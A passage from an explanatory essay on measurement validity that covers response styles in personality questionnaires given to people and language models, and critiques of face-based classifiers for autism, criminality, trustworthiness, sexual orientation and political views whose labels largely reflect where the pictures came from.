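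Arias et al. fitted both kinds of model and compared them on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines fit to the data with a penalty for complexity, so that lower scores are better. For the made-up words, the factor model scored 8,749 and a model with three classes scored 7,701. In those three classes, about half of the respondents gave scattered answers, 41% mostly chose "very inaccurate" and 8% stayed near the midpoint. For the extraversion words, the factor model scored better, with 10,063 against 10,464 for the three-class model, and the classes were just people with low, medium and high scores.

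They also checked whether a higher answer always indicated more of the supposed trait, as it should if the trait is real. It did for extraversion, but for the made-up words, a model that let the answers fall in any order fitted much better.

A third set of items tested the claim that unrelated questions don't form a factor, and the items did not form one. This is weaker support for Rhemtulla and colleagues than it appears, because the items came from a scale whose author had chosen them for being almost uncorrelated.

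Comparing class and factor models can therefore expose response styles, but it would probably not reveal that respondents understood a word differently. The 310 people with assorted ideas of gavagai did differ by degrees in how changeable they thought their chosen trait was. Finding out that they had chosen different traits required asking them. When the comparison favors a factor model, as it did for extraversion, a continuous attribute is plausible, but the result doesn't show what that attribute is.

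### The same problem in language models

Researchers also give personality questionnaires to language models, and many have reported stable profiles. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models and found that response styles accounted for most of the differences between them.

Their test relies on items worded in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas a respondent who simply favours high numbers will agree with both. If the trait and the bias are independent, then across respondents

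covariance of the average answers to the two kinds of item = variance of the bias − variance of the trait.

A negative correlation means that respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and a positive correlation means the reverse. The correlations for five personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people, and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the language models. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items.

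Alpha did not reveal this bias. The models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with all or nearly all items worded in one direction, but on balanced scales the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones, but still present.

These results concern differences between models. Developers train many models to behave similarly, which could leave little trait variation to detect even if each model had a stable character. Meyer and colleagues also caution against concluding that language models have no dispositions.

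### What this means for a predicted label

Suppose a company asks people to rate photographs for "authenticity" and trains a model on the ratings. Each rater might consistently apply their own private standard. If most of these standards happen to favour smiling, the ratings will correlate with ratings of friendliness, and the model will predict new ratings fairly well. All of this can happen even if the raters have no shared idea of what authenticity is.

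Torres Irribarra argues in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?* that validation should consider what an instrument is for. If the company only wants to know which photographs its raters will like, a mixture of standards may do little harm. The mixture would matter a great deal if the company used the model to screen job applicants for authenticity.

Several people can rate the same photograph, which allows a check that the gavagai study did not. Raters who are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other probably have different things in mind. This check isn't possible if one language model does all the rating, and the model's consistency is a poor substitute. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven language models as judges by making small edits to what they were judging. Some judges scored at least 0.90 for keeping their verdict when an edit left the relevant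 quality alone. Their typical score on this measure was 0.945, but they scored only 0.319 for changing their verdict when an edit did alter that quality.

Asking raters what they understood is more direct, but researchers rarely do it. Wolf's dissertation, *Validity and Validation* (2022), which Maul supervised, cites a review of 283 psychological and educational tests. Reports gave a reliability coefficient for 76.3% of the tests, a factor analysis for 58%, and evidence of how people arrived at their answers for only 1.8%.

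Wolf proposes showing each item to five people at a time. They answer it, put it in their own words, define its main terms and explain their answer. At least two researchers then judge whether each person understood the item as intended. The researchers reword the item if necessary and try it on five more people. Wolf tentatively suggests accepting an item once about 20 people have seen the final version and at least 80% of them have understood it.

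One item Wolf tested asked whether people had ever had an experience of "love or compassion" that stood out from all others. One person said yes because she felt intense love all the time. Another had a loving fiancée, family and friends but said no because no particular experience came to mind. Some people described only love and others only compassion, and the researchers concluded that the item should not combine the two. They could not have found these problems with alpha, which can't be calculated for a single item.

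The same questions would work for people who label photographs or compare chatbot answers. Asking them can show that a label means several things to the people who apply it, but agreement on its meaning would not show that it refers to anything real. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could probably have explained the word to one another, even though no such substance exists.

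## How picture sources and labelling give the answer away

In many image collections, nobody looked at each photograph and chose its label, so researchers can't ask labellers what they meant. Each label came from the website, search result or police file where someone found the photograph, and the lighting, cropping and facial expression also depended on that source.

### Photographs from autism websites

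In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces to Kaggle, a site where people share data for machine learning. He labelled half of them autistic and half not. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, he had downloaded the pictures labelled autistic from websites about autism, and nobody had confirmed the diagnoses. The other pictures came from across the internet.

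Researchers used the collection largely because they had no alternative. *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* calls it the only public set of its kind and reports that Piosenka couldn't get pictures of autistic children from any institution or verifiable source. The collection once contained 3,014 pictures, and removing the obviously wrong ones left 2,936. It has no clinical history, as *Empirical Study of Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis Using Facial Images* acknowledges before training models on it. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the collection.

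Many of these studies reported high scores. In *Improved Transfer-Learning-Based Facial Recognition Framework to Detect Autistic Children*, Akter and colleagues mention that the pictures vary in quality, alignment and perspective, and crop them all to one size. Their best model was 90.67% accurate, according to a summary in *Application of artificial intelligence in modern healthcare*. Akter and colleagues also looked for subtypes of autism with k-means clustering, which divides data into however many groups the user asks for, and reported 92.10% accuracy for two subtypes. The clustering used no clinical information, so the groups could only reflect how the pictures looked. The same method would divide pictures of any object into two groups that a model could learn to tell apart.

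Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that the differences in pose, lighting and expression would make any real facial difference harder to detect. That makes 90% accuracy more suspicious. If pose and lighting varied in the same way in both halves of the collection, the faces would have to differ a great deal for a model to do so well. More likely, the two halves varied in different ways, because people choose pictures for an autism website for different reasons than for other sites. A model can score 90% from differences between websites alone, as in the earlier example with two websites. This is an inference from how Piosenka gathered the pictures, and testing it would require knowing where each one came from.

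The labels may also be wrong. Suppose a fifth of the children pictured on the autism websites were not autistic, perhaps because they were siblings or child models, and all the other labels were correct. A perfect detector of autism would then agree with only 90% of the labels, and a model that scored higher would have to be reproducing some of the labelling mistakes.

Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, agrees with Bishop that nobody can diagnose autism from a face, but she considers the relationship between facial features and autism a valid subject for research. The face and brain develop at around the same time before birth, so differences in one might reflect differences in the other. A study that avoided these faults would need a large, tightly controlled set of photographs, taken with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis.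 Andrews and colleagues say that, on current medical knowledge, autistic people do not look different from other people. If so, such a study would find no difference, but the question would still be valid.

Even a real difference in averages might be useless for diagnosis. Suppose a facial measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Ranking children by that measurement would give an AUC of only about 0.64.

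### Retractions and consent

Springer Nature came across the collection in 2025 while looking into two suspect papers. It began retracting papers on 16 November and planned to retract 38 publications, removing the full text of all but one. By March 2026 it had nearly finished, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS had retracted others. Wiley had retracted two of its three papers in 2023 as part of an unrelated investigation. Dozens of papers from other publications still carried no warning.

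Kaggle had removed the collection by May 2022, but Piosenka put it on Google Drive and other people posted copies. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a polemical blog post about papers built on dubious datasets, describes one copy that someone had enlarged to 3,374 pictures. In April 2026, the journal *Heliyon* issued an expression of concern about a paper that used it.

Springer Nature objected both that the data were unreliable and that nobody had obtained consent. These are separate problems, since consent from every family would not have shown which children were autistic. Piosenka treated them as one when a Kaggle user challenged him, replying that the pictures were already public and that nothing could be more ethical than helping to detect autism early. But that defence depends on accurate labels, because pictures of children who may or may not be autistic are a poor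 basis for detecting autism.

### Labels from a search engine

The "abnormality" classifier mentioned earlier was 89.5% accurate on four categories, where random guessing would give 25%. In *Human Abnormality Classification using Combined CNN-RNN Approach*, Kabir, Safir and colleagues say they created their own dataset because none existed for detecting "drug addiction, autism, criminal mentality, etc." from facial expressions. They probably labelled the pictures by search term, as Andrews and colleagues infer, which is an even looser method than Piosenka's.

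If the pictures came from a web search, the label "autistic" means only that a search engine associated a picture with the word. Andrews and colleagues say that every person in the sample autism pictures Kabir and colleagues published has a chromosomal disorder. They add that such disorders are about as common among autistic people as in the general population. A model trained on such pictures would miss most autistic people and wrongly flag people with Down syndrome as autistic.

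The "criminal" label matches its supposed meaning even less well. Most of the pictures were probably mugshots, and a mugshot shows only that the police arrested someone. That person may not have committed a crime, and people who commit crimes don't necessarily have a "criminal mentality". The four categories are also mutually exclusive, so the model has no correct answer for an autistic man with a conviction.

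With better pictures and confirmed diagnoses, a researcher could study autism or drug addiction separately instead of grouping them as "abnormality". "Criminal mentality" would first need a definition and a way to measure it.

Labels from search results can be just as bad even when the target is real and can be verified. Smut Clyde describes a Kaggle collection of 1,024 "stroke faces" that its compiler took from Google Images. It includes celebrities, drawings, a crying infant and people with Bell's palsy, which also makes one side of the face droop. Many of the pictures came from a plastic surgeon's "before" and "after" pages. Doctors can confirm a stroke with a brain scan, so a hospital could build a proper collection.

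### Identity photographs and "criminality"

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) answer critics of their study, which trained models to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The study used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. The two groups' photographs came from different sources. A program gathered the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the web. Of the 730 photographs of "criminals", 330 came from published notices of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

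Wu and Zhang's best model, a neural network, reached an AUC of 0.954 and an accuracy of 89.51%, compared with 60.7% for always answering "non-criminal". They concluded that they had established "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

Every criminal's picture came from the police and every non-criminal's picture came from the web, so any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the label perfectly. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) showed in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that a model can score highly by using such a difference. They trained a simple classifier to separate 1,721 mugshots from 1,721 pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs. Using only the directions of edges in small patches of the image, it was 95.86% accurate on held-out pictures. They then gave it 689 pictures from a third collection,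 FERET, whose subjects they expected to have almost no convictions, and it classified 63% of the pictures as criminals.

Bowyer and colleagues were mainly imitating a study by Hashemi and Hall that had reported 97% accuracy. The study's "criminal" pictures were printed mugshots that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had digitised with a single model of camera. Its other pictures came from five unrelated collections and were in a different file format from the mugshots. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged the different sources but thought the difference might have helped the model only slightly. The journal later retracted the paper because Hashemi and Hall had not sought ethics approval, according to McGill University. That reason has no bearing on whether the 97% figure was meaningful.

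Wu and Zhang took more care, cropping each picture to the face and upper neck, converting it to grey, evening out the brightness and removing traces of image compression. They also added random noise to mask any signature left by the camera. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88% under the heaviest noise, so it had been using some fine detail, which could equally have been skin texture or traces of a camera. Models that used only the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, lost just 2 to 6 percentage points.

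Facial landmarks depend on expression, because the corners of the mouth move when someone smiles, although they don't depend on the camera, as Wu and Zhang say. Three measurements separated the groups in their study. On scales from 0 to 1, the criminals' upper lips were on average about 20% more curved, the angle from the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were about 6% closer together. (Wu and Zhang's text swaps the first two percentages; the order here follows their table of averages.) Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, points out that a smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. People tend to choose flattering pictures for a company website, but not for a wanted notice. A difference in smiling explains the lip and mouth measurements well, though it doesn't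 obviously explain the eyes.

Wu and Zhang reply that they controlled for smiling, but not for subtler differences such as relaxed versus strained expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the average non-criminal faces, even when prompted, and found them only "somewhat more relaxed". Wu and Zhang suggest that Western critics may read the faces differently. That may be true, but a relaxed face is still an expression, and it can depend on who is taking the picture and why. Without a control for this, their models may have been detecting expressions rather than the permanent structure of the face.

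Wu and Zhang have a better answer to the objection about clothing. Andrews and colleagues note that the three sample criminals seem to be wearing black T-shirts, while the three non-criminals have white collars. Wu and Zhang say that they published the full portraits only as illustrations and gave the models just the faces. But about half of the non-criminals had university degrees, and Wu and Zhang apologise for not controlling for social class. They had no access to the records they needed, and they expect that controlling for class would have lowered the scores.

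Two other checks in the study were less informative than Wu and Zhang thought. When they assigned labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only an intrinsic difference between criminals and non-criminals could explain the original result. The test is good evidence against memorisation. But random labels have no connection with where a picture came from, so accuracy would also have fallen if the model had learned to recognise police photographs. They also took four casual photographs of each of ten students and found that the models' answers were consistent more than 83% of the time. This tested the models' reliability, but they did not say how many of the students the models had classified as criminals.

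Wu and Zhang also complain that journalists ignored the base rate. They assume that 0.36% of people commit crimes, that the model flags 89% of criminals, and that it also flags 7% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%.

The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to give such a model to the police, a use Wu and Zhang themselves oppose. But it doesn't refute the criticism, because it is based on the assumption that the model detects criminals. The 7% false alarm rate comes from pictures people had put on websites, and the rate could be far higher for innocent men photographed by the police.

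### Conviction, offending and impossible labels

A researcher could fix much of this by photographing everyone in the same room with the same camera and instructions, and by matching the groups for income and education. But the label would still record what the police and courts had decided. Calling Bullshit cites research in which unattractive defendants were more likely to be found guilty, and suggests that the model may have learned which faces are "convictable". If judges react to a man's face, a model can predict their verdicts from it, even if his face has no connection with his conduct.

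Wu and Zhang had claimed that their method was free of human bias. In their reply, they call it "a serious oversight" to have treated a conviction as the truth. They still think experts could ensure objective labels, meaning correct legal decisions that are not influenced by the appearance of the accused. That would remove one bias, but it requires knowing who is really guilty, and we rely on courts to determine that. The labels for the 330 wanted suspects were even weaker, since a wanted notice records only a suspicion.

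Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no one could build a general detector of criminality from faces. They imagine a series of pictures of one man. In the first he has never thought of committing a crime, in the second he has decided to commit one, in the third he has done it, in the fourth he is in prison, and in the last he is free again. A developer has to label each picture. Labelling them all "criminal" assumes that some people are born criminals and that this shows in their faces. Changing the label partway through assumes that forming a plan, carrying it out or hearing a verdict changes a person's face. What counts as a crime also varies by place and time, and a change in the law doesn't change anyone's face. For example, recreational marijuana use is illegal under US federal law but legal in some states.

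This is a strong argument that a face could not reveal criminality, but it doesn't rule out a model predicting a criminal record. "Had a conviction on the day of the photograph" is a clear label, and a model could probably beat chance on pictures of a whole population because convicted people are more often men. Bowyer and colleagues assume that a workable label needs a matching change in the face, but a prediction needs only a correlation. Such a model would be detecting sex, age or poverty, so it would be wrong to call it a criminality detector however well it scored.

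The limited evidence from better-matched pictures suggests that most of the apparent signal comes from the pictures' source. Bowyer and colleagues describe two Cornell University studies in which people, rather than models, tried to pick out criminals by their faces. The first study mixed mugshots with pictures of students on campus, and some groups succeeded. The second took all its pictures from the same source. Accuracy was low, though still above chance, and the researchers concluded that context other than the face was probably a major influence.

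Bowyer and colleagues suggest that anyone still unconvinced compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. The group photograph controls for the source very well because both faces come from the same picture. Twins are an odd test of the theory that people are born criminals, because they share the inherited features that are supposed to matter. A believer could therefore dismiss a failure to tell them apart.

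They also propose that journals reject any study whose labels coincide completely with its sources. This rule is easy to check and would have excluded both criminality studies. But it would have allowed the earlier two-website example, where the overlap was only 90% and the website alone still gave an AUC of 0.9.

### Looking trustworthy

In their reply, Wu and Zhang say they only wanted to find out whether a machine could learn people's first impressions of strangers. Their study doesn't fit that description, because the labels came from police files rather than from people's impressions. The only impressions they collected came from 50 students, who judged seven computer-generated average faces.

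In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020) started from people's impressions. They built an algorithm that estimates how trustworthy people would judge a face to be, using cues such as the muscle contractions involved in smiling. When they applied it to European portraits, the estimates rose between 1500 and 2000, which they took as a sign that social trust had risen.

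Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that the study confused looking trustworthy with behaving in a trustworthy way. A dishonest person can smile, and so can someone in discomfort. In their *Author Correction* of September 2022, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues accepted that they had used the wrong terms and changed "trustworthiness" to "perceived trustworthiness". They said the algorithm estimates how raters would judge a face and was never meant to measure actual trustworthiness.

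Under that name, raters are the right people to supply the label, because the attribute consists of their judgements. But Spanton and Guest report that the algorithm's scores for real faces correlated only 0.22 with human ratings. If the algorithm always gives the same face the same score, noise in the ratings could fully explain so low a correlation only if their reliability were about 0.05 (0.22 squared), which would make them almost entirely noise. A more likely reason is that Safra and colleagues trained the algorithm on computer-generated white faces, which differed from one another more clearly than real faces do. Training on photographs of real and more varied people might well improve it.

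Most of the raters came from rich Western countries, and Spanton and Guest doubt that many people in historical Europe would have shared the raters' impressions. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, a later replication, defines its target more carefully as the ratings participants would give if they could not see a portrait's historical cues. It also acknowledges that the algorithm inherits the participants' other biases.

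The corrected study still uses perceived trustworthiness as a proxy for social trust, and the new name does not justify doing so. Spanton and Guest point out that few people could afford a portrait, so the sitters were mostly wealthy white men. They also found the historical evidence weak, because the link with democratic values was not statistically significant in one set of portraits and did not hold in the other after adjusting for the passage of time. That adjustment matters because any two things that both rose over five centuries will be correlated. More portraits would make the trend in appearances more certain, but showing how much people trusted one another would require evidence of behaviour, such as how often they lent money to strangers without security.

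## Predicting sexual orientation and politics from faces

Sexual orientation and political views are easier to label than criminality or trustworthiness, because people can report their own. Attempts to predict them from faces have still caused a long dispute, mostly about what the models detect.

This research began in 2017, when Kosinski and Wang reported in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* that a model could often tell from photographs of two people's faces which of them was gay. The paper appeared in a psychology journal in 2018, and Kosinski and Wang have since answered their critics in a long note with the same title.

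### What the 2018 study found

The study used 35,326 photographs of white people from public profiles on an American dating website. It labeled each person's sexual orientation according to whether they were looking for men or women, and it left out bisexual people.

Kosinski and Wang cropped each photograph to the face and fed it to VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. They condensed the 4,096 numbers it produces for each face to 500, then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from them whether the person was labelled gay or straight. Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight person, the model correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw single photographs were right 61% of the time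 for men and 54% for women.

These figures are AUCs, although many accounts call them accuracy, and the difference has confused both sides. Critics objected that about 93% of people are straight, so a program that called everyone straight would beat the 91%. Kosinski and Wang conceded this unnecessarily, since such a program has an AUC of only 0.5. In a more useful example of theirs, 70 of 1,000 men are gay, and a model with an AUC of 0.91 ranks all 1,000 by how likely they are to be gay. The top 100 would include 47 of the gay men, whereas a random 100 would include about seven.

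Kosinski and Wang claimed that photographs predict sexual orientation and that much of the signal comes from fixed features, such as the shape of the jaw. They connected those features to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual exposure to male hormones before birth affects both the face and sexual orientation. If so, gay men should tend to have more feminine faces than straight men, and lesbians more masculine faces than straight women. Accurate prediction would be enough to support their warning that photographs threaten gay people's privacy, but the claims about anatomy and hormones need separate evidence.

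Most of that evidence came from a second model, which saw only the positions of landmarks on the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and edge of the face. With five photographs per person, it reached 85% for men and 70% for women. The outline of the face alone gave 75% and 63%. People can't easily change the outline of their face, so Kosinski and Wang thought grooming was unlikely to explain the result.

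Andrews and colleagues describe how the researchers tested whether gay men's faces were more feminine. The researchers trained another model to tell women from men, then used its estimate that a face was female as a measure of femininity. But women and men also differ in make-up, expression and how they pose, so the model might rate a man's face as feminine because he smiled or held the camera high.

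Kosinski and Wang have given two accounts of the hormone theory that don't quite match. Andrews and colleagues quote an early version of the paper, in which they wrote that the results "provide strong support" for the theory. In their later note, Kosinski and Wang write that fitting the theory "does not prove that theory" and instead count the fit as evidence that the model is valid. Cronbach and Meehl would count a successful prediction as evidence for both a theory and a test, but only if no rival explanation predicts the same result.

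### Make-up, glasses and camera angle

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell suggested a rival explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, which was that the model had learned how people present themselves. In the average faces that Kosinski and Wang published, the straight woman seems to wear eyeshadow, unlike the lesbian, and the gay man has traces of glasses. Kosinski and Wang had also noticed such differences, including in smiling, necklines and baseball caps.

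Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions. Gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses and to say they liked how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, and among men under 31 they were 75% more likely. There was no such difference among men in their forties, which fits an explanation based on fashion better than one based on prenatal hormones. Kosinski and Wang had also suggested that testosterone might explain why the average straight man had darker skin, but straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could also explain it.

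The survey answers alone predicted women's orientation quite well. Given one straight woman and one lesbian, a rule that guesses the one who says she wears eyeshadow is straight, and tosses a coin if their answers are the same, is right 63% of the time. Such a rule scores 50% plus half the difference between the two groups, so straight women must have been about 26 percentage points more likely to say they wore eyeshadow. Adding six more questions, on topics such as lipstick, hair length and outdoor work, raised the score to 70%, compared with the 71% the neural network had reached for women from one photograph. Height, which grooming doesn't change, gave only 51%.

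So for women, differences in how people present themselves can produce a score as high as the network's. This doesn't prove that the network relied on those differences, because the survey asked about people's habits, not about the photographs in the study. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also gave no comparable score for men, for whom the network did better.

Make-up can't directly explain the success of the model that used only facial landmarks, but camera angle might. A camera held below the face makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above, while gay men and lesbians more often hold the camera level. Those habits would make gay men appear to have the narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads that Kosinski and Wang reported. Consistent with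 this, the nostrils are more visible in the average straight man than in the average gay man, and less visible in the average straight woman than in the average lesbian.

Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, so its output should reflect features that stay the same from one photograph to the next. That training probably reduces the influence of pose and expression but doesn't remove it. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained classifiers on the network's output. One distinguished happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time, and another identified faces turned to the right with no errors on 576 test images.

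They also reply that dating photographs don't seem especially revealing, because human judges did no better with them than earlier judges had with standardised ones. But elsewhere in the same note they say that people may miss cues that an algorithm can use. That applies to cues from posing as much as to those from anatomy. Other evidence from human judges favours the critics. In an early study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people identified gay men about 58% of the time from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures their friends had posted.

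### A replication with a source problem

In a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs of people aged 18 to 35 from many countries. Leuner also trained a model on pictures blurred into a grid of 25 coloured squares, which show nothing about the shape of a face. These are the AUCs with one photograph per person:

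| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and Wang, neural network | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner, neural network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, landmarks only | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Leuner's models also predicted orientation from dating photographs, but they did better on women, whereas the original models did better on men. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study and among the worst in the replication. If the models were detecting the effects of prenatal hormones on the face, we would expect the same parts of the face to matter in both studies. These differences are only moderate evidence against the anatomical claim, because the samples differed in age and race, and Leuner notes that some of the straight women were transgender.

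The coloured squares did as well as the landmarks. They may have carried information about skin tone, but also about make-up, lighting or the type of phone.

Leuner's data also have a fault that Kosinski and Wang's main sample, which came from a single site, doesn't have. Leuner's first dating site had too few gay members, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. Every straight person's photograph came from the first site, while the two gay sites supplied about 90% of the photographs retrieved of gay men and 93% of those of gay women. If the final sample kept those proportions, a model that recognised only the website would have an AUC of about 0.95 for men and 0.96 for women, by the earlier formula for two websites. Leuner's models scored far lower, so they can't have recognised the website reliably. But even faint traces of the website, such as the way it compressed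 images, could account for much of their success.

In one of three further checks on what information the models used, Leuner tested them on six photographs in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had changed their own appearance. Each of the three people posed once to match a straight stereotype and once to match a gay one, changing the camera angle, glasses, and facial hair or make-up. All three of Leuner's models gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner calculated that this would happen by chance once in 512 times and concluded that such changes did not affect the models.

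The calculation treats each label as an independent coin toss, but VGG-Face was built to give similar output for two pictures of the same person, so the labels aren't independent. A model that labelled everyone straight would also pass. A model's score could also change a good deal from one picture to the other without changing the label. The model that was given only coloured squares passed too, probably because, as Leuner suggests, each pair had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes. That model had no information about the shape of the face, so passing the test is no evidence that a model relies on it.

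Leuner also concluded that head pose had no correlation with orientation, because the correlations were weak. The largest was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to one side. Leuner had already thrown out the photographs with the most extreme up-and-down or sideways angles. If the angles follow bell curves and the two groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59, and the neural network reached only 0.68 for men. Head pose could therefore explain a substantial part of the result for men.

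The check on facial hair counts against the critics. In Leuner's sample, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair. When Leuner balanced the groups so that half of each had it, the network's AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. A similar check on glasses could hardly have changed the result for men, because 20% of both gay and straight men wore them. Among women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but that was too few straight women for Leuner to test the effect.

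Kosinski and Wang count Leuner's thesis and a 2022 paper by an unrelated researcher, Dawei Wang, as successful replications. Both replicate the finding that photographs predict orientation, but the 2022 paper, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, supports the critics' explanation of it. It found that gay men uploaded brighter pictures than straight men, and that even a thin border of background predicted orientation better than chance.

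Independent data are especially useful here because the original data have been questioned. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, published by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), describes an anonymous group's attempt to reproduce the 2018 results from the files that Kosinski and Wang posted. The study used only about half of its photographs, after removing some people at random to balance the groups. When the anonymous group shuffled the data and repeated this selection five million times, it was always left with between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, but the paper reports 3,947. In a later version of the files, shuffling the data once reduced every AUC to below 0.57.

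The group concluded that someone must have put the data in order by hand. Gelman was less sure and had not run the code. A score that close to chance might mean that the original result was wrong, but it could also arise if the shuffle separated the labels from their faces. Without a check of the code, it is hard to treat the score as strong evidence against the original result.

Sexual orientation is real, but people don't fall neatly into two groups. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, about 6% of people called themselves gay or lesbian and about 4% were attracted only to their own sex, while 10% of men and 20% of women felt at least some attraction to their own sex. Bjornsdottir (2021) found that viewers' judgements of faces correlated with how strongly the person pictured was attracted to women and men, and not only with the person's category. The cue in men was facial expression.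 Training a model only on people who seek partners of only one sex doesn't show whether it would detect these degrees of attraction.

### Politics from a million profile pictures

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) applied a similar method to photographs of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given photographs of one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm correctly told which was which 73% of the time among American Facebook users. Accuracy was 66% for a 100-question personality test taken by the same people, and about 55% for human judges in earlier studies.

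The sample included only people who identified as liberal or conservative. On the dating site, Kosinski left out centrists, libertarians and people who said they did not know. Facebook users had to give a political label and answer two questions about voting consistently. Separating liberals from conservatives is easier than placing everyone on a political scale. Kosinski also acknowledges that the labels are relative, since someone who feels liberal in Mississippi might feel conservative in Massachusetts.

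Age, sex and ethnicity explain only a little of the result. When Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three, the score for Facebook users fell from 73% to 71%. Kosinski also used software to measure head orientation, facial expression, glasses and facial hair. Head orientation alone predicted politics correctly 58% of the time, and facial expression alone did so 57% of the time. All the measured features together reached 59%.

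The 14-point gap between 59% and 73% includes the effect of everything the algorithm used that Kosinski's list failed to capture, so it can't be treated as the contribution of anatomy. The list had nothing on make-up, lighting, the distance of the camera or the sharpness of the picture. The software also measured pose and expression imperfectly. Its estimates correlated only 0.72 on average with those of human raters, so some of the influence of those cues remains in the gap.

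A rough calculation shows how many weak cues would be enough. Suppose each cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the cues are independent. Let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a d of about 0.29, and an AUC of 0.73 to about 0.87. When cues combine, their values of d² add up:

0.87² / 0.29² ≈ 9.

About nine cues, each as weak as head orientation, would therefore reach 73% with no contribution from anatomy. Real cues overlap, so it would take more than nine, and nobody has shown that there are so many. Kosinski accepts that expression, pose and similar features, if measured better, might explain the whole result.

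### Photographs taken in a laboratory

In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) tried to remove those cues when taking the pictures. They photographed 591 people, mostly students in their early twenties, at an American university. Participants wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved, and wiped their faces until no make-up came off. They pulled back their hair, relaxed their faces and looked straight at a camera in a fixed position. None of the sexual orientation studies described above had controls like these.

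After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, a model trained on the pictures predicted scores on a five-item scale of political views with a correlation of 0.22 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.30). A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in political views. For two groups of equal size, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, well below the 0.73 from Facebook pictures. The stricter photographs may explain the lower score, but the model also had far fewer examples to learn from.

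The paper reports that human raters did about as well, with a correlation of 0.21, but that figure is much weaker evidence. A single rating per face correlated only 0.02 with the person's views. The 0.21 comes from averaging 11 ratings, which was possible for only 145 faces. It was also the highest of 15 results, and with 13 ratings the correlation was 0.02 again. Averaging 11 ratings can multiply a correlation by at most √11 (about 3.3), so we would expect no more than about 0.07. The rest is probably due to chance in which faces got 11 ratings.

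The best evidence that the laboratory model learned something general comes from 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada. Without further training, it predicted their parties from official portraits with a correlation of 0.13. It can't have learned how politicians pose, because it had never seen their portraits. But Kosinski and colleagues point out that voters on the left and right may prefer different faces in a candidate, so a difference among politicians might not exist among their voters.

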